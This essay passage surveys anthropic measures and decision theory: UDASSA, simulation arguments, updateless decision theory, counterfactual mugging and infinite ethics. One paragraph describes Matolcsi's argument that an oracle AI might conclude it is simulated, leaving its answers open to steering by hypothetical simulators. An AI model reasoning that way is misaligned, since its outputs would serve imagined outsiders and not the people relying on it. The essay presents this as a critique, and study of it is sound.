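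Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that points to an observer in it. Suppose a world's laws and initial state take 500 bits to specify, Anna's place in it takes 100 and Ben's takes 110. If we ignore all longer programs, Anna's weight is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ and Ben's is 2⁻⁶¹⁰, so hers is 1,024 times as great. If Anna and Ben have exactly the same experience at this moment, and it is yours too, you should be about 99.9% confident that you are Anna. A third observer whose world takes 520 bits and whose place in it takes 80 would have the same weight as Anna. A program that listed everything in Anna's mind might need a million bits, so it would add almost nothing to her weight.

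This helps with infinite worlds because, however many observers a world contains, their pointers must get longer as one goes on, and their total weight is finite. *PSA*, a forum post about the debate over measures, credits UDASSA with explaining why we aren't Boltzmann brains. If such a brain appears once in 10⁵⁰⁰ years, as Scott Alexander assumed, writing down the year in which one appears takes about 1,660 bits, compared with 34 bits for the present age of the universe in years.

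However, a program can locate a Boltzmann brain more briefly by pointing to you and then adding an instruction to find the first identical brain after the stars have burned out. If the instruction takes 20 bits, that brain has about a millionth of your weight. Later matches need longer pointers, so together they add only a finite amount. Boltzmann brains therefore lose their infinite majority, but how much weight they keep depends on the length of that one short instruction, which depends on the programming language.

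In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney derives several predictions from the theory. The laws of physics should fit into a short program, and no much simpler program should produce observers nearly as easily. The universe shouldn't be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist. There shouldn't be vastly more aliens than humans or, as the doomsday argument also concludes, vastly more people in the entire future than are alive today. The prediction about size looks doubtful given how many galaxies there are, although a smaller universe might need a longer program.

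List members discussed that argument in the thread *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), which Dai had started. Russell Standish, a mathematician, pointed out that "doomsday" need only be a fall in population, perhaps to a billion over two centuries. The philosopher Günther Greindl rejected the whole approach, arguing that an observer-moment experiences itself however unlikely it was to be picked, just as someone wins the lottery although each ticket will almost certainly lose. This is true, but winning can still be evidence about the lottery. If you don't know whether it sold ten tickets or ten million, winning should make you think ten is more likely than you did before.

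Finney also worried that UDASSA conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under many-worlds, the universe splits so often that a pointer to one observer must specify an enormous number of quantum outcomes, which leaves each observer with almost no weight. He preferred to conclude that the universe has a single history, in which a short pseudo-random program generates what looks like chance from a small seed. That seed would have fixed everything about our lives before the Big Bang.

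This conclusion isn't necessary. A hundred coin tosses add 100 bits to the pointer for each branch, which divides the branch's weight by 2¹⁰⁰. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ branches, so the many-worlds universe as a whole weighs as much as one world without any tosses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended UDASSA in 2011, treats the rule for sampling a branch as one more law of nature, which we infer from past observations as we do the other laws.

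### Copies, thick computers and landmarks

In UDASSA, even exact copies of an observer add weight. If someone makes a copy of Ben who is as easy to find as the original, two programs of 610 bits now output his experience, and its weight doubles. Finney also says an observer-moment's weight depends on the share of its universe's resources it uses. He concludes that if people ever miniaturise minds or speed them up, we should be surprised to find that we are one of those minds, unless there are many more of them to compensate.

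Under UDASSA, a simulation counts for more when it runs on a thicker computer, and Christiano considered this an advantage. Suppose a computer two atoms thick is running a simulation of you, and someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both keep running it. If two thin computers count for more than one thick one, the split creates something of moral importance, and it is hard to say at what instant. UDASSA avoids this question because there was already one pointer to each layer before the split. Christiano recognised serious shortcomings in the theory, including its arbitrary measure of complexity, but he knew of no other framework he would have felt comfortable using for a real decision.

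A drawback of UDASSA is that a simulation counts for twice as much on a computer that is twice as thick. In reply to Christiano, Dai imagined that you live on the thick computer and its keeper offers you a choice. Either you move to a computer half as thick, or the keeper tosses a coin and shuts you down if it lands tails. Both options halve your expected weight, so they are equal under UDASSA. Hardly anyone would be indifferent, since you wouldn't feel the move to a thinner computer.

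The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the unequal weights. He imagines a million identical people in numbered rooms, and a pointer that gives a person's room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010). On a machine whose programs use three symbols, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so you should consider yourself 27 times more likely to be in room 1 than in room 10. The people are equally real and have the same experiences, so it is hard to see why the length of a numeral should matter to any of them. Carlsmith grants that some inequality of this kind may be unavoidable with infinitely many rooms, and he counts the theory's handling of infinity in its favour.

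His more damaging objection is that we have almost no idea what the theory implies. The shortest pointer might pick out a region of space, a causal structure or a random member of some class of observers, and these give different answers. The pointer might not be a separate part of the program. Christiano's result about thick computers assumes that the pointer picks out atoms or places. If it picks out computations instead, thickness may not matter.

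David Matolcsi describes a stranger consequence in a sequence of posts that begins with *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). A civilisation could make itself easier to find by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, and everyone who lived near it would be given more weight. Rival civilisations would have a reason to build larger ones. This is odd if the weights measure how real people are.

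### Why Dai gave it up

Dai came up with UDASSA but had abandoned it by 2007. His argument against self-selection concerns a prisoner whose brain a mad scientist has scanned and uploaded. The scientist will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner correctly guesses whether a fair ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, the scientist makes 90 more copies of the prisoner before asking. All the copies run identically, so they must give the same answer.

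The die has a 1/10 chance of showing 0, which leaves 91 prisoners, and a 9/10 chance of showing another number, which leaves one. Under self-selection, the prisoner therefore has a probability of 9.1/(9.1 + 0.9), or 0.91, of being in a world where the die shows 0. But Dai would guess "not 0", because that answer supports the family in nine times as many worlds and the number of copies makes no difference to the family.

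Finney replied that the case doesn't show that 0.91 is wrong. If the copies ran for days and grew into 91 different people, the idea that you were probably one of them would seem compelling, and you would still guess "not 0" for your family's sake. Another member, Stathis Papaioannou, noted that the problem would change if the family were copied too, or if the reward were selfish. Dai accepted that the probability has intuitive appeal, but asked why we should bother with it if we end up ignoring it.

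The prisoner can use the self-selection probability and still choose correctly. The family gets one payment per world, not one per copy, so each of the 91 prisoners can claim only 1/91 of the credit for it. Guessing "0" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 of a payment, and guessing "not 0" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. Dai reached the same nine-to-one ratio directly. His example shows that self-selection is unnecessary for this choice, but not that it is false. Dai later developed updateless decision theory, which doesn't use self-selection.

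A reader of *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, in which Dai reposted his arguments, questioned the figure of 0.91 itself. If a program must find the prisoner and then specify which copy, the last step takes about log₂(90), or 6.5, more bits. The copies would then share the original's weight, and the probability of a 0 would stay at about 0.1. Finney's claim that copies count requires each copy to be as easy to find as a single prisoner would be. Which assumption is right depends on the shortest pointer, which nobody knows.

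Dai's other argument is about computability. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), he imagines aliens who sell black boxes that they say solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Scientists test a sample in every way they can think of and find no errors. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses UDASSA, which allows only computable worlds, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and concludes that the box has been right by chance.

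A colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that the AI could at least believe in a box that works for all programs of up to S bits. Dai answered that the AI would assign this a probability of only about 2⁻ˢ, because such a box contains S bits of information that no shorter program can generate. Even after the box had worked for all programs up to some large S, the AI would assign a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that it works for programs 100 bits longer, whereas a human would become steadily more confident.

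Finney was prepared to side with the AI. He regarded a real halting oracle as no more possible than a true contradiction, so however many tests the box passed, the aliens must be cheating. Goertzel argued that no finite mind can distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources". His point weakens the example, because scientists can only check answers they can work out themselves. An AI with UDASSA can explain those answers by supposing that the box is a very fast computer, so it need not expect the box to fail any test people could carry out. But Goertzel's point doesn't justify assigning a probability of exactly zero to something we can describe and can't rule out.

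Switching to a more powerful kind of computer doesn't help, since each kind has a halting problem it can't solve. Dai tried weighting sets by the length of their descriptions in a formal language of set theory, but this weighting gives zero probability to a device that could decide every statement about sets. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he adds that no universal computer is uniquely suited to define the weights, and warns that an AI programmed with UDASSA might be stuck forever believing that everything is computable.

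### Whether a simulation has to run

Bostrom has also argued that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, we may well be in one. If every unsimulated person has 999 simulated counterparts, for example, the chance that we are simulated is 99.9%. This way of counting assumes that running a simulation brings its inhabitants into existence, or at least makes more of them.

Tegmark questioned that assumption in 2007. The time that people in a simulated world experience is part of that world and doesn't depend on the computer's speed, so the computer could store their whole history at once instead of computing it moment by moment. The storage format shouldn't matter to them either, so the computer could compress the history into a set of laws and an initial state. Tegmark thinks the result might fit on a memory stick, with no processor. He finds it absurd that the existence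 of a memory stick could determine whether the world described on it is real, and at Level IV that world exists with or without the memory stick. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a conscious being in Conway's Game of Life, who would have experiences even if nobody ever ran the game.

If running a simulation adds nothing to the existence of the simulated world, the 999 counterparts exist whether or not anyone builds a computer, and we can't learn where we are by counting computers. Tegmark leaves open whether a world exists "more" if somebody runs it, and considers this question part of the measure problem.

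In UDASSA, running a simulation adds weight to its inhabitants, but sometimes very little. Suppose a simulated world takes 600 bits to specify and locating one of its inhabitants takes another 100. That inhabitant has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ even if nobody runs the simulation. If someone runs it in a universe that takes 1,000 bits to specify, and another 200 bits locate the inhabitant inside the computer, this adds only 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, so turning the computer off would make almost no difference. But if the simulation begins with detailed scans of particular brains, so that specifying it directly takes a million bits, nearly all the inhabitants' weight comes from the computer.

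The physicist Markus Müller reaches a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), which is about what an observer should expect to experience next. An earlier version, *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), states that shutting down a simulation does not generally end its inhabitants' existence, and that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

UDASSA doesn't directly answer Müller's question, because it doesn't link one observer-moment to the next. In Dai's example, a person is copied, and then the copy is copied. UDASSA can weight the three resulting people equally. But it doesn't determine whether the person, before any copying, should expect to remain the original with probability 1/3, because there will be three people, or 1/2, because the original is copied only once.

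Bruno Marchal bases physics on what an observer should expect to experience next. In *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (2000), he assumes that you would survive if a sufficiently detailed digital copy replaced your brain. You would then also survive if a machine scanned and destroyed you in Brussels and rebuilt you in both Washington and Moscow. You couldn't predict which city you would see, even if the whole process were deterministic. Your expectations shouldn't change if one reconstruction happened a year late or if either city were a simulation, since you wouldn't notice.

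Marchal then introduces a universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program by doing a few steps of each in turn. It passes through the present state of your brain infinitely often, with many different continuations. If it is running somewhere, a prediction of what happens when you drop a pen has to account for all of these continuations. The laws of physics would be whatever regularities hold across most of them. Finally, Marchal argues that nobody needs to run the dovetailer, because its computations already exist as facts of arithmetic.

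Someone who thinks a computation produces experience only when something physical carries it out will reject this last step. The argument also lacks a rule for weighting the continuations, as Marchal acknowledges. He considers ten virtual cities, one a copy of Washington and nine identical copies of Moscow. If identical experiences count only once, Washington and Moscow each have a probability of 1/2. But applying the same principle to every possible next input to your brain implies you should expect to see white noise. Marchal concludes that something is wrong with the principle, but doesn't find a replacement.

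### Simulations as a problem for prediction

Matolcsi (2026) objects that most interpretations of probability make it hard to avoid concluding that we are probably in a simulation, and that this conclusion makes our predictions absurd. Weighting by simplicity does not prevent this. If it takes 150 bits to locate the real version of your present moment in a universe, its weight within that universe is 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Suppose a later civilisation there runs 2⁴⁰ simulations of this moment, each taking 170 bits to locate. Together they have a weight of 2⁻¹³⁰, about a million times that of the real version. If every simulation stops after a minute, you should be almost certain that your world is about to end.

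Matolcsi had earlier applied this reasoning to an AI, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. An oracle has to predict whether war or peace with some aliens is more likely to satisfy the President. Ordinary evidence strongly favours war, but the oracle reasons that simulating only an oracle and its question for a short time takes few resources, so simulated oracles may greatly outnumber real ones. It must then predict what the simulators will do, and they could influence its answer by deciding how their simulations turn out.

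Tegmark could reply that running simulations adds no observers, but a defender of UDASSA can't, because copies add weight under UDASSA. An observer could also be more likely to be in the real world, if simulations are rare or hard to locate. Matolcsi himself responds by asking which action to take instead of which prediction is probable.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz offers a different defence, that rationality requires us to give negligible credence to scenarios in which our experiences deceive us. He notes that this doesn't by itself rule out all simulations. David Chalmers has argued that a simulated person's ordinary beliefs, such as that there is a table in the room, can still be true. But Schwarz's rule does apply to a simulation that lasts a few minutes and begins with false memories, which is the kind that takes little compute and causes the problem for Matolcsi's oracle. UDASSA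 contains no such rule, because a program's length doesn't depend on whether the observer it produces is deceived.

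## How to choose and what to value if everything exists

Dai had taken Matolcsi's step from predictions to actions 25 years earlier. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, imagined an oracle whose job is to promote social welfare by answering questions. The oracle isn't conscious, so most reference classes would leave it out. For each question, it finds every copy of itself, in all possible worlds, that is considering the same question. It predicts what would happen across those worlds if all the copies gave each possible answer, and gives the answer with the best results. It never needs to work out which copy it is. Dai thought people could choose in the same way.

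Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed. You win $3 if it shows heads and lose $1 if it shows tails. Copies of you with the same evidence exist in heads worlds and in tails worlds. If they all accept, the copies in heads worlds gain $3 each and those in tails worlds lose $1 each. You can compare these outcomes without assigning a probability to your own coin showing heads. Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the List, objected that you still have to know how much weight each group has. If the tails group has ten times the weight, you should refuse. Mallah was right, because Dai's procedure doesn't need a reference class but still needs a measure. In the same exchange, however, Dai argued that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory, because beliefs that never affect your actions could be anything.

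In 2002 Dai drafted a fuller framework and noticed that probability and utility are interchangeable. Suppose a rescue is worth 10 in world A, which has a probability of 0.8, and 40 in world B, which has a probability of 0.2. Probability times value is 8 in each world. An agent who gives each world a probability of 0.5 and values each rescue at 16 will make the same choices. So you can't decide whether a thicker computer gives its inhabitants more measure without deciding how much those inhabitants matter.

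The 2002 framework, unlike the oracle, could approve an inferior choice, because it tested only whether any one copy could do better by switching while all the others stuck to that choice. For example, two copies might each receive $10 if both press the left button, $1 if both press the right button, and nothing if they press different buttons. Pressing the right button passes the test, since a copy who switches alone gets nothing. The oracle would choose the left button for both copies at once.

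### Updateless decision theory

Dai returned to choosing for all copies at once in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that introduced what people now call updateless decision theory, or UDT. The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. Its designer gives it a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. A physical universe is one such program, with S inside it as a subroutine. For each possible output, S estimates how all the programs would run if it returned that output on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimate must also cover programs that contain a different algorithm with the same outputs as S.

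This agent never uses evidence to rule out worlds. If nothing in a world depends on what S returns on input X, that world adds the same amount to every option's value and so doesn't affect the choice. In many cases the result is the same as ordinary learning. In Dai's example, an agent predicts draws from an urn with five red and five white balls and wants the best average score over all possible orders. Its best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as someone who updates would.

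The two methods give different answers in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. You learn that the coin landed heads. Dai writes this as a short program in which the agent starts with $100, and with a perfect predictor the results are:

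| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads compares $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, so it refuses. A UDT agent compares the average payoffs of the two policies, $5,050 for paying and $100 for refusing, so it pays. Paying can be the better policy even if Omega often predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, paying averages 50 + 5,000q dollars and refusing averages 5,100 − 5,000q, so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

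Paying looks foolish to someone who thinks that only the heads world exists, because the money is lost and nobody receives the $10,000. If the tails world is just as real, paying secures a large benefit for someone very like you. But anyone designing an agent before the toss would want it to pay either way, so the case for UDT doesn't depend on the tails world being real.

### Optimising mathematics

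Dai suggested Level IV as the "default setting" for a general decision theory. He argued that we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and that even if they don't, we may care about some of them directly. An agent with this default would have preferences over all of mathematics and would try to "optimize" the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

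S is a program, so what it returns on input X is a mathematical fact, and so is everything that follows from it. The agent's deliberation is the computation that determines these facts, though it doesn't alter them, since mathematical facts never change. The agent doesn't know what they are until it has finished deliberating.

An agent that knew every mathematical truth could not deliberate like this. If S in fact pays, "S refuses" is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent couldn't work out what refusing would lead to. UDT therefore needs a theory of logical uncertainty, which would give probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent can't yet prove or refute. People do this informally, as when computer scientists bet on whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Dai had no general method and assumed a "mathematical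 intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. He called the rule of maximising expected utility over them a temporary placeholder. He also left open how to translate vague human preferences into precise ones about mathematical structures.

The missing theory matters if Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for money when the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, it is odd in every structure, so no counterpart of yours in Level IV collects $10,000 because it was even. Whether to pay then depends entirely on how much weight an agent should give to the uncertainty it had before it learned the digit.

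Level IV causes another difficulty even with an ordinary coin. Suppose S pays. Our laws then produce a history in which you pay, but another structure matches that history until the last moment, when you refuse and its laws don't explain why. If S refuses, the reverse is true. Both histories exist whatever you decide, and your decision determines only which one follows from simple laws. This matters if structures are weighted by simplicity, because the lawful history then far outweighs the other, just as lawful worlds outweigh those that turn to jello. Without some kind of weights, it is hard to see what a choice could accomplish.

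Critics of Dai's default doubt that an agent should take Level IV seriously. They accept that reasoning about all computable worlds is a good way to make predictions, but say this doesn't mean that those worlds exist. They also expect agents who care about all of mathematics to lose out to agents who care only about the universe around them. Defenders reply that a careful agent can't treat Level IV as negligible, because the whole takes less information to describe than almost any single universe in it, much as a universal dovetailer can be a very short program. The critics call this circular, because it assumes that program length is the right measure of what is likely to exist. That is a fair criticism of the argument from simplicity, but Dai's default requires only that Level IV might exist. And even if agents who care about all of mathematics do lose out, that doesn't make their beliefs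 false.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, another LessWrong post, tries to specify what such an agent would want. It treats each universe as an infinite string of bits, weights the strings by the universal distribution and requires utility to be bounded. Its example is an agent from Conway's Game of Life that wants as many gliders as possible. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. To extend this goal to every universe, the post defines a way to interpret any string of bits as the history of a grid, then assigns utility to cells that obey the rules of Life and to gliders among them. One commenter objected that this leaves most of the problem unsolved, because a glider in our universe might be a pattern of charges in a computer, and the interpretation would have to identify that pattern as a glider.

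According to the same post, an agent will discount the future very slowly, however steeply its utility function does so. The agent may care little about the distant future of any one string, but that future is also the beginning of another string the agent cares about. Another commenter doubted that the universal distribution determines how much anyone should care about a universe, and suggested that it may only limit how much a finite being can care.

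### What the weights mean

Dai had listed the possible meanings of such weights in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009):

1. Only one possible world is real, and the weights are your beliefs about which one.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are your beliefs about which one you are in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each one.

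He thinks all four suffer from arbitrariness. The weights you have before observing anything should represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information, such as the choice of programming language behind it. Appealing to useful information that evolution built into our genes doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because evolution would have had to acquire that information by something like updating, from earlier weights that were just as arbitrary.

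Dai leans towards the fourth reading, the caring measure, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits this may just add one more hard problem to the many we already have about values. This reading also fits his 2002 observation. If the numbers are the same, the last three readings lead to the same choices and differ only in what could justify the numbers.

A commenter objected that if no fact determines which world is real, one might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Since infinitely many such worlds exist, the commenter saw no reason to worry about worlds that are hard to improve. Dai replied that people care about those other worlds too and want to make them better. They don't adopt the wishful prior for the same reason that they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite value.

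He then asked whether the commenter would put all their money into lottery tickets if convinced that all possible worlds are real. Suppose a $1 ticket wins $1 million in one world in ten million. The ticket is worth 10 cents to someone who cares about all these worlds equally. It is worth about $100 to someone who cares a thousand times as much about each world where they win, and that person should buy as many as they can. Someone who wouldn't buy them must already care about ordinary worlds.

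The commenter called this a good point but wasn't quite satisfied. Wishing had failed in the past, and to the commenter this seemed to be evidence about which world they would go on experiencing. On the caring measure, people for whom wishing always worked also exist, and your memories show only that you aren't one of them. In the reply, Dai explains why most of us needn't fear that the caring measure will change our behaviour, but gives no argument against a person who cares only about the worlds where they win. Such a person would buy the tickets and wouldn't be making a mistake by their own standards.

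### Infinite good and bad

The weights also have to solve a problem in ethics. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, considers a world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Each of us can do only a finite amount of good, and in the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding a finite amount to an infinite one changes nothing. Someone who judges actions by the total value of the world would therefore have to be indifferent between causing a holocaust and preventing one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. Even a small probability that the world is infinite causes it, because the expected totals are then infinite too. Modern cosmology already makes an infinite world likely, according to Bostrom, and the existence of Level IV would make it certain.

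The simplest answer, which Carlsmith gives in *On infinite ethics*, is to count the difference you make and ignore the total. Raising ten people's welfare by one unit each adds ten units, however many other people there are. Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, on many ways of extending ethics to infinite worlds, someone who can affect only a finite part may reason as if only that part existed. This is a good answer for people who consider only what their own action causes, but a UDT agent in Level IV can't use it, because its choice is also the choice of infinitely many copies. Every donation then helps infinitely many people, and every papercut, as Carlsmith puts it, is "an infinity of pain", so the agent has to compare two infinities to weigh a donation against a papercut.

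No method of ranking worlds with infinitely many people can both treat everyone equally and always rank a world higher if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Carlsmith imagines an infinite line of people, of whom every fourth has a good life in one world and every second in another. The second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. But the people with good lives in one world can be paired one-to-one with those in the other, and so can the people without good lives, so a rule that ignores who is who must rank the worlds as equal. Carlsmith's impression is that most philosophers would give up equal treatment.

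Simplicity weights make a person's welfare count for more when the person is easier to specify, as UDASSA does with probabilities. Suppose the people in an infinite row of rooms have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If everyone has a welfare of 1, the total is 1 rather than infinite. But suppose only four people exist, all with a welfare of 1, in rooms 101 to 104. Their total value is almost zero, and moving them to the first four rooms would raise it to 15/16. If the move also required filling every other room with someone suffering at −1, the total would still be 7/8, so a person who used these weights would accept infinite suffering to change four happy people's room numbers. Carlsmith makes this objection with different weights, which don't have a finite total, but it also works with the weights used here.

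Carlsmith also notes that the totals become infinite again if welfare rises from room to room as fast as the weights fall. Christiano suggested to him that a single moment of experience can contain only so much pleasure, which would keep the totals finite, but Carlsmith considers this a way of dodging the example.

The caring measure does not imply that the person in room 101 is less real than the person in room 1. But if the weights are only preferences, it is hard to see why they should depend on program length. Scott Garrabrant, another writer on LessWrong, has proposed caring about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their laws. Matolcsi answers in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) that he could equally well rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving half his concern to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on.

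### Matolcsi's allocation of care

Matolcsi's own proposal is Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). You divide your concern among many distributions over worlds and moments, and you can get only a limited amount of value from each. One of them might cover all of space and time, with a discount of 1% per billion years since the Big Bang. If you give it 2% of your concern, filling the whole universe with joy would satisfy 2% of your utility function. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars as you thought would not raise that share. The limit also prevents a religion with a tiny weight from overriding everything else by promising an infinite reward.

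Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his concern to distributions based on mathematical simplicity, yet he acts almost entirely as if our world were simple. He compares this to a policy of getting a sword only if you have seen many dragons. People can do more for the kind of world they seem to live in, whether that is a dramatic one with dragons or a simple one with orderly physics. Someone in an orderly world could still affect the dramatic ones if, say, a drama-loving god had chosen an orderly world as a training ground. Matolcsi gives such stories the same 0.1%, then divides by four because they are contrived. His influence on the other 99.9% of his concern is then about 0.025% of the whole, compared with 0.1% for simple worlds, so the other worlds account for a fifth of his total influence. He lowers that fifth to 1% because he seems to live at a crucial time for simple worlds and has little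 idea what would help the others. He concludes that in practice he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often, and admits that the numbers are made up.

The framework can also deal with fine-tuning. Suppose two physical theories look equally good, but a million worlds all permit life under theory A and only one does under theory B. Someone who favours theories in proportion to the number of observers like them will give B odds of one in a million. Matolcsi thinks this is far too low, so he gives some weight to improving the average inhabited world if B is true. In one version of his calculation, he gives a weight of 0.5 to the distribution of all inhabited worlds, and 0.05 each to the distributions of A's and B's inhabited worlds. Nearly all inhabited worlds belong to A, so he bets on B as if its probability were 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%.

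That is a sensible figure, but it follows directly from the chosen weights. If the two smaller weights were 0.2, B would get 0.2/0.9, or 22%. Matolcsi names this as the main drawback of OSAC, since he could adjust the weights to get the answer he wanted. He deals with the golden obelisks just as freely, by adding a "no shenanigans" clause that excludes such tricks. These choices are legitimate if the weights are just his values, but then no one else can use OSAC to decide what to value.

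Valuing averages within a distribution also has an implication that makes Matolcsi uncomfortable. A person who cares only about reducing suffering would have a reason to settle empty planets with people whose lives are tolerable, because this lowers the average suffering among living beings, even though it doesn't help anyone who is already suffering elsewhere.

### Doing without a measure

The post *PSA* suggests a third option besides objective weights and the caring measure, which is to add everything up without weights. It is inspired by the philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives infinite sums values among the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. One construction of the hyperreals represents a sum by its running totals. An endless line of people with a welfare of 1 each has the totals 1,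 2, 3 and so on. Raising the first person's welfare to 2 makes the totals 2, 3, 4 and so on, each larger by one. A finite good deed therefore makes an infinite world better, which removes the paralysis.

However, if a new person with a welfare of 1 joins the front of the original line, the sequence is still 1, 1, 1 and so on, so the totals don't change. The extra person changes the totals only if the line already had an empty place for them. Order matters even more when there is both good and bad. If infinitely many people at +2 alternate with infinitely many at −1, the total grows without limit, but if three people at −1 follow each person at +2, it falls without limit.

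Bostrom considered hyperreal values in 2011, and Carlsmith points out a further problem with them. Suppose the welfare of people in a line is 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on. The running totals are then 1, −1, 0, repeated forever. To give the totals a single hyperreal value, one must choose which positions count, and nothing about the people is a reason to prefer one choice over another. Depending on the choice, the world is better than an empty one, worse, or equal to it.

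*PSA* acknowledges that the approach depends on order and doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains. A commenter added that counting worlds can't give the right odds for a biased coin, which has two outcomes with unequal chances. The post's author replied that one would integrate over the outcomes within a universe, as quantum mechanics already does, and add up only the computations that lead to one's observations. The author also hopes that simple worlds will recur more often among all computations, so that something like the simplicity weights would emerge from the sum. But one can't add up all computations without ordering them, and the only principled order the author can think of comes from a universal computer, which someone would still have to choose.
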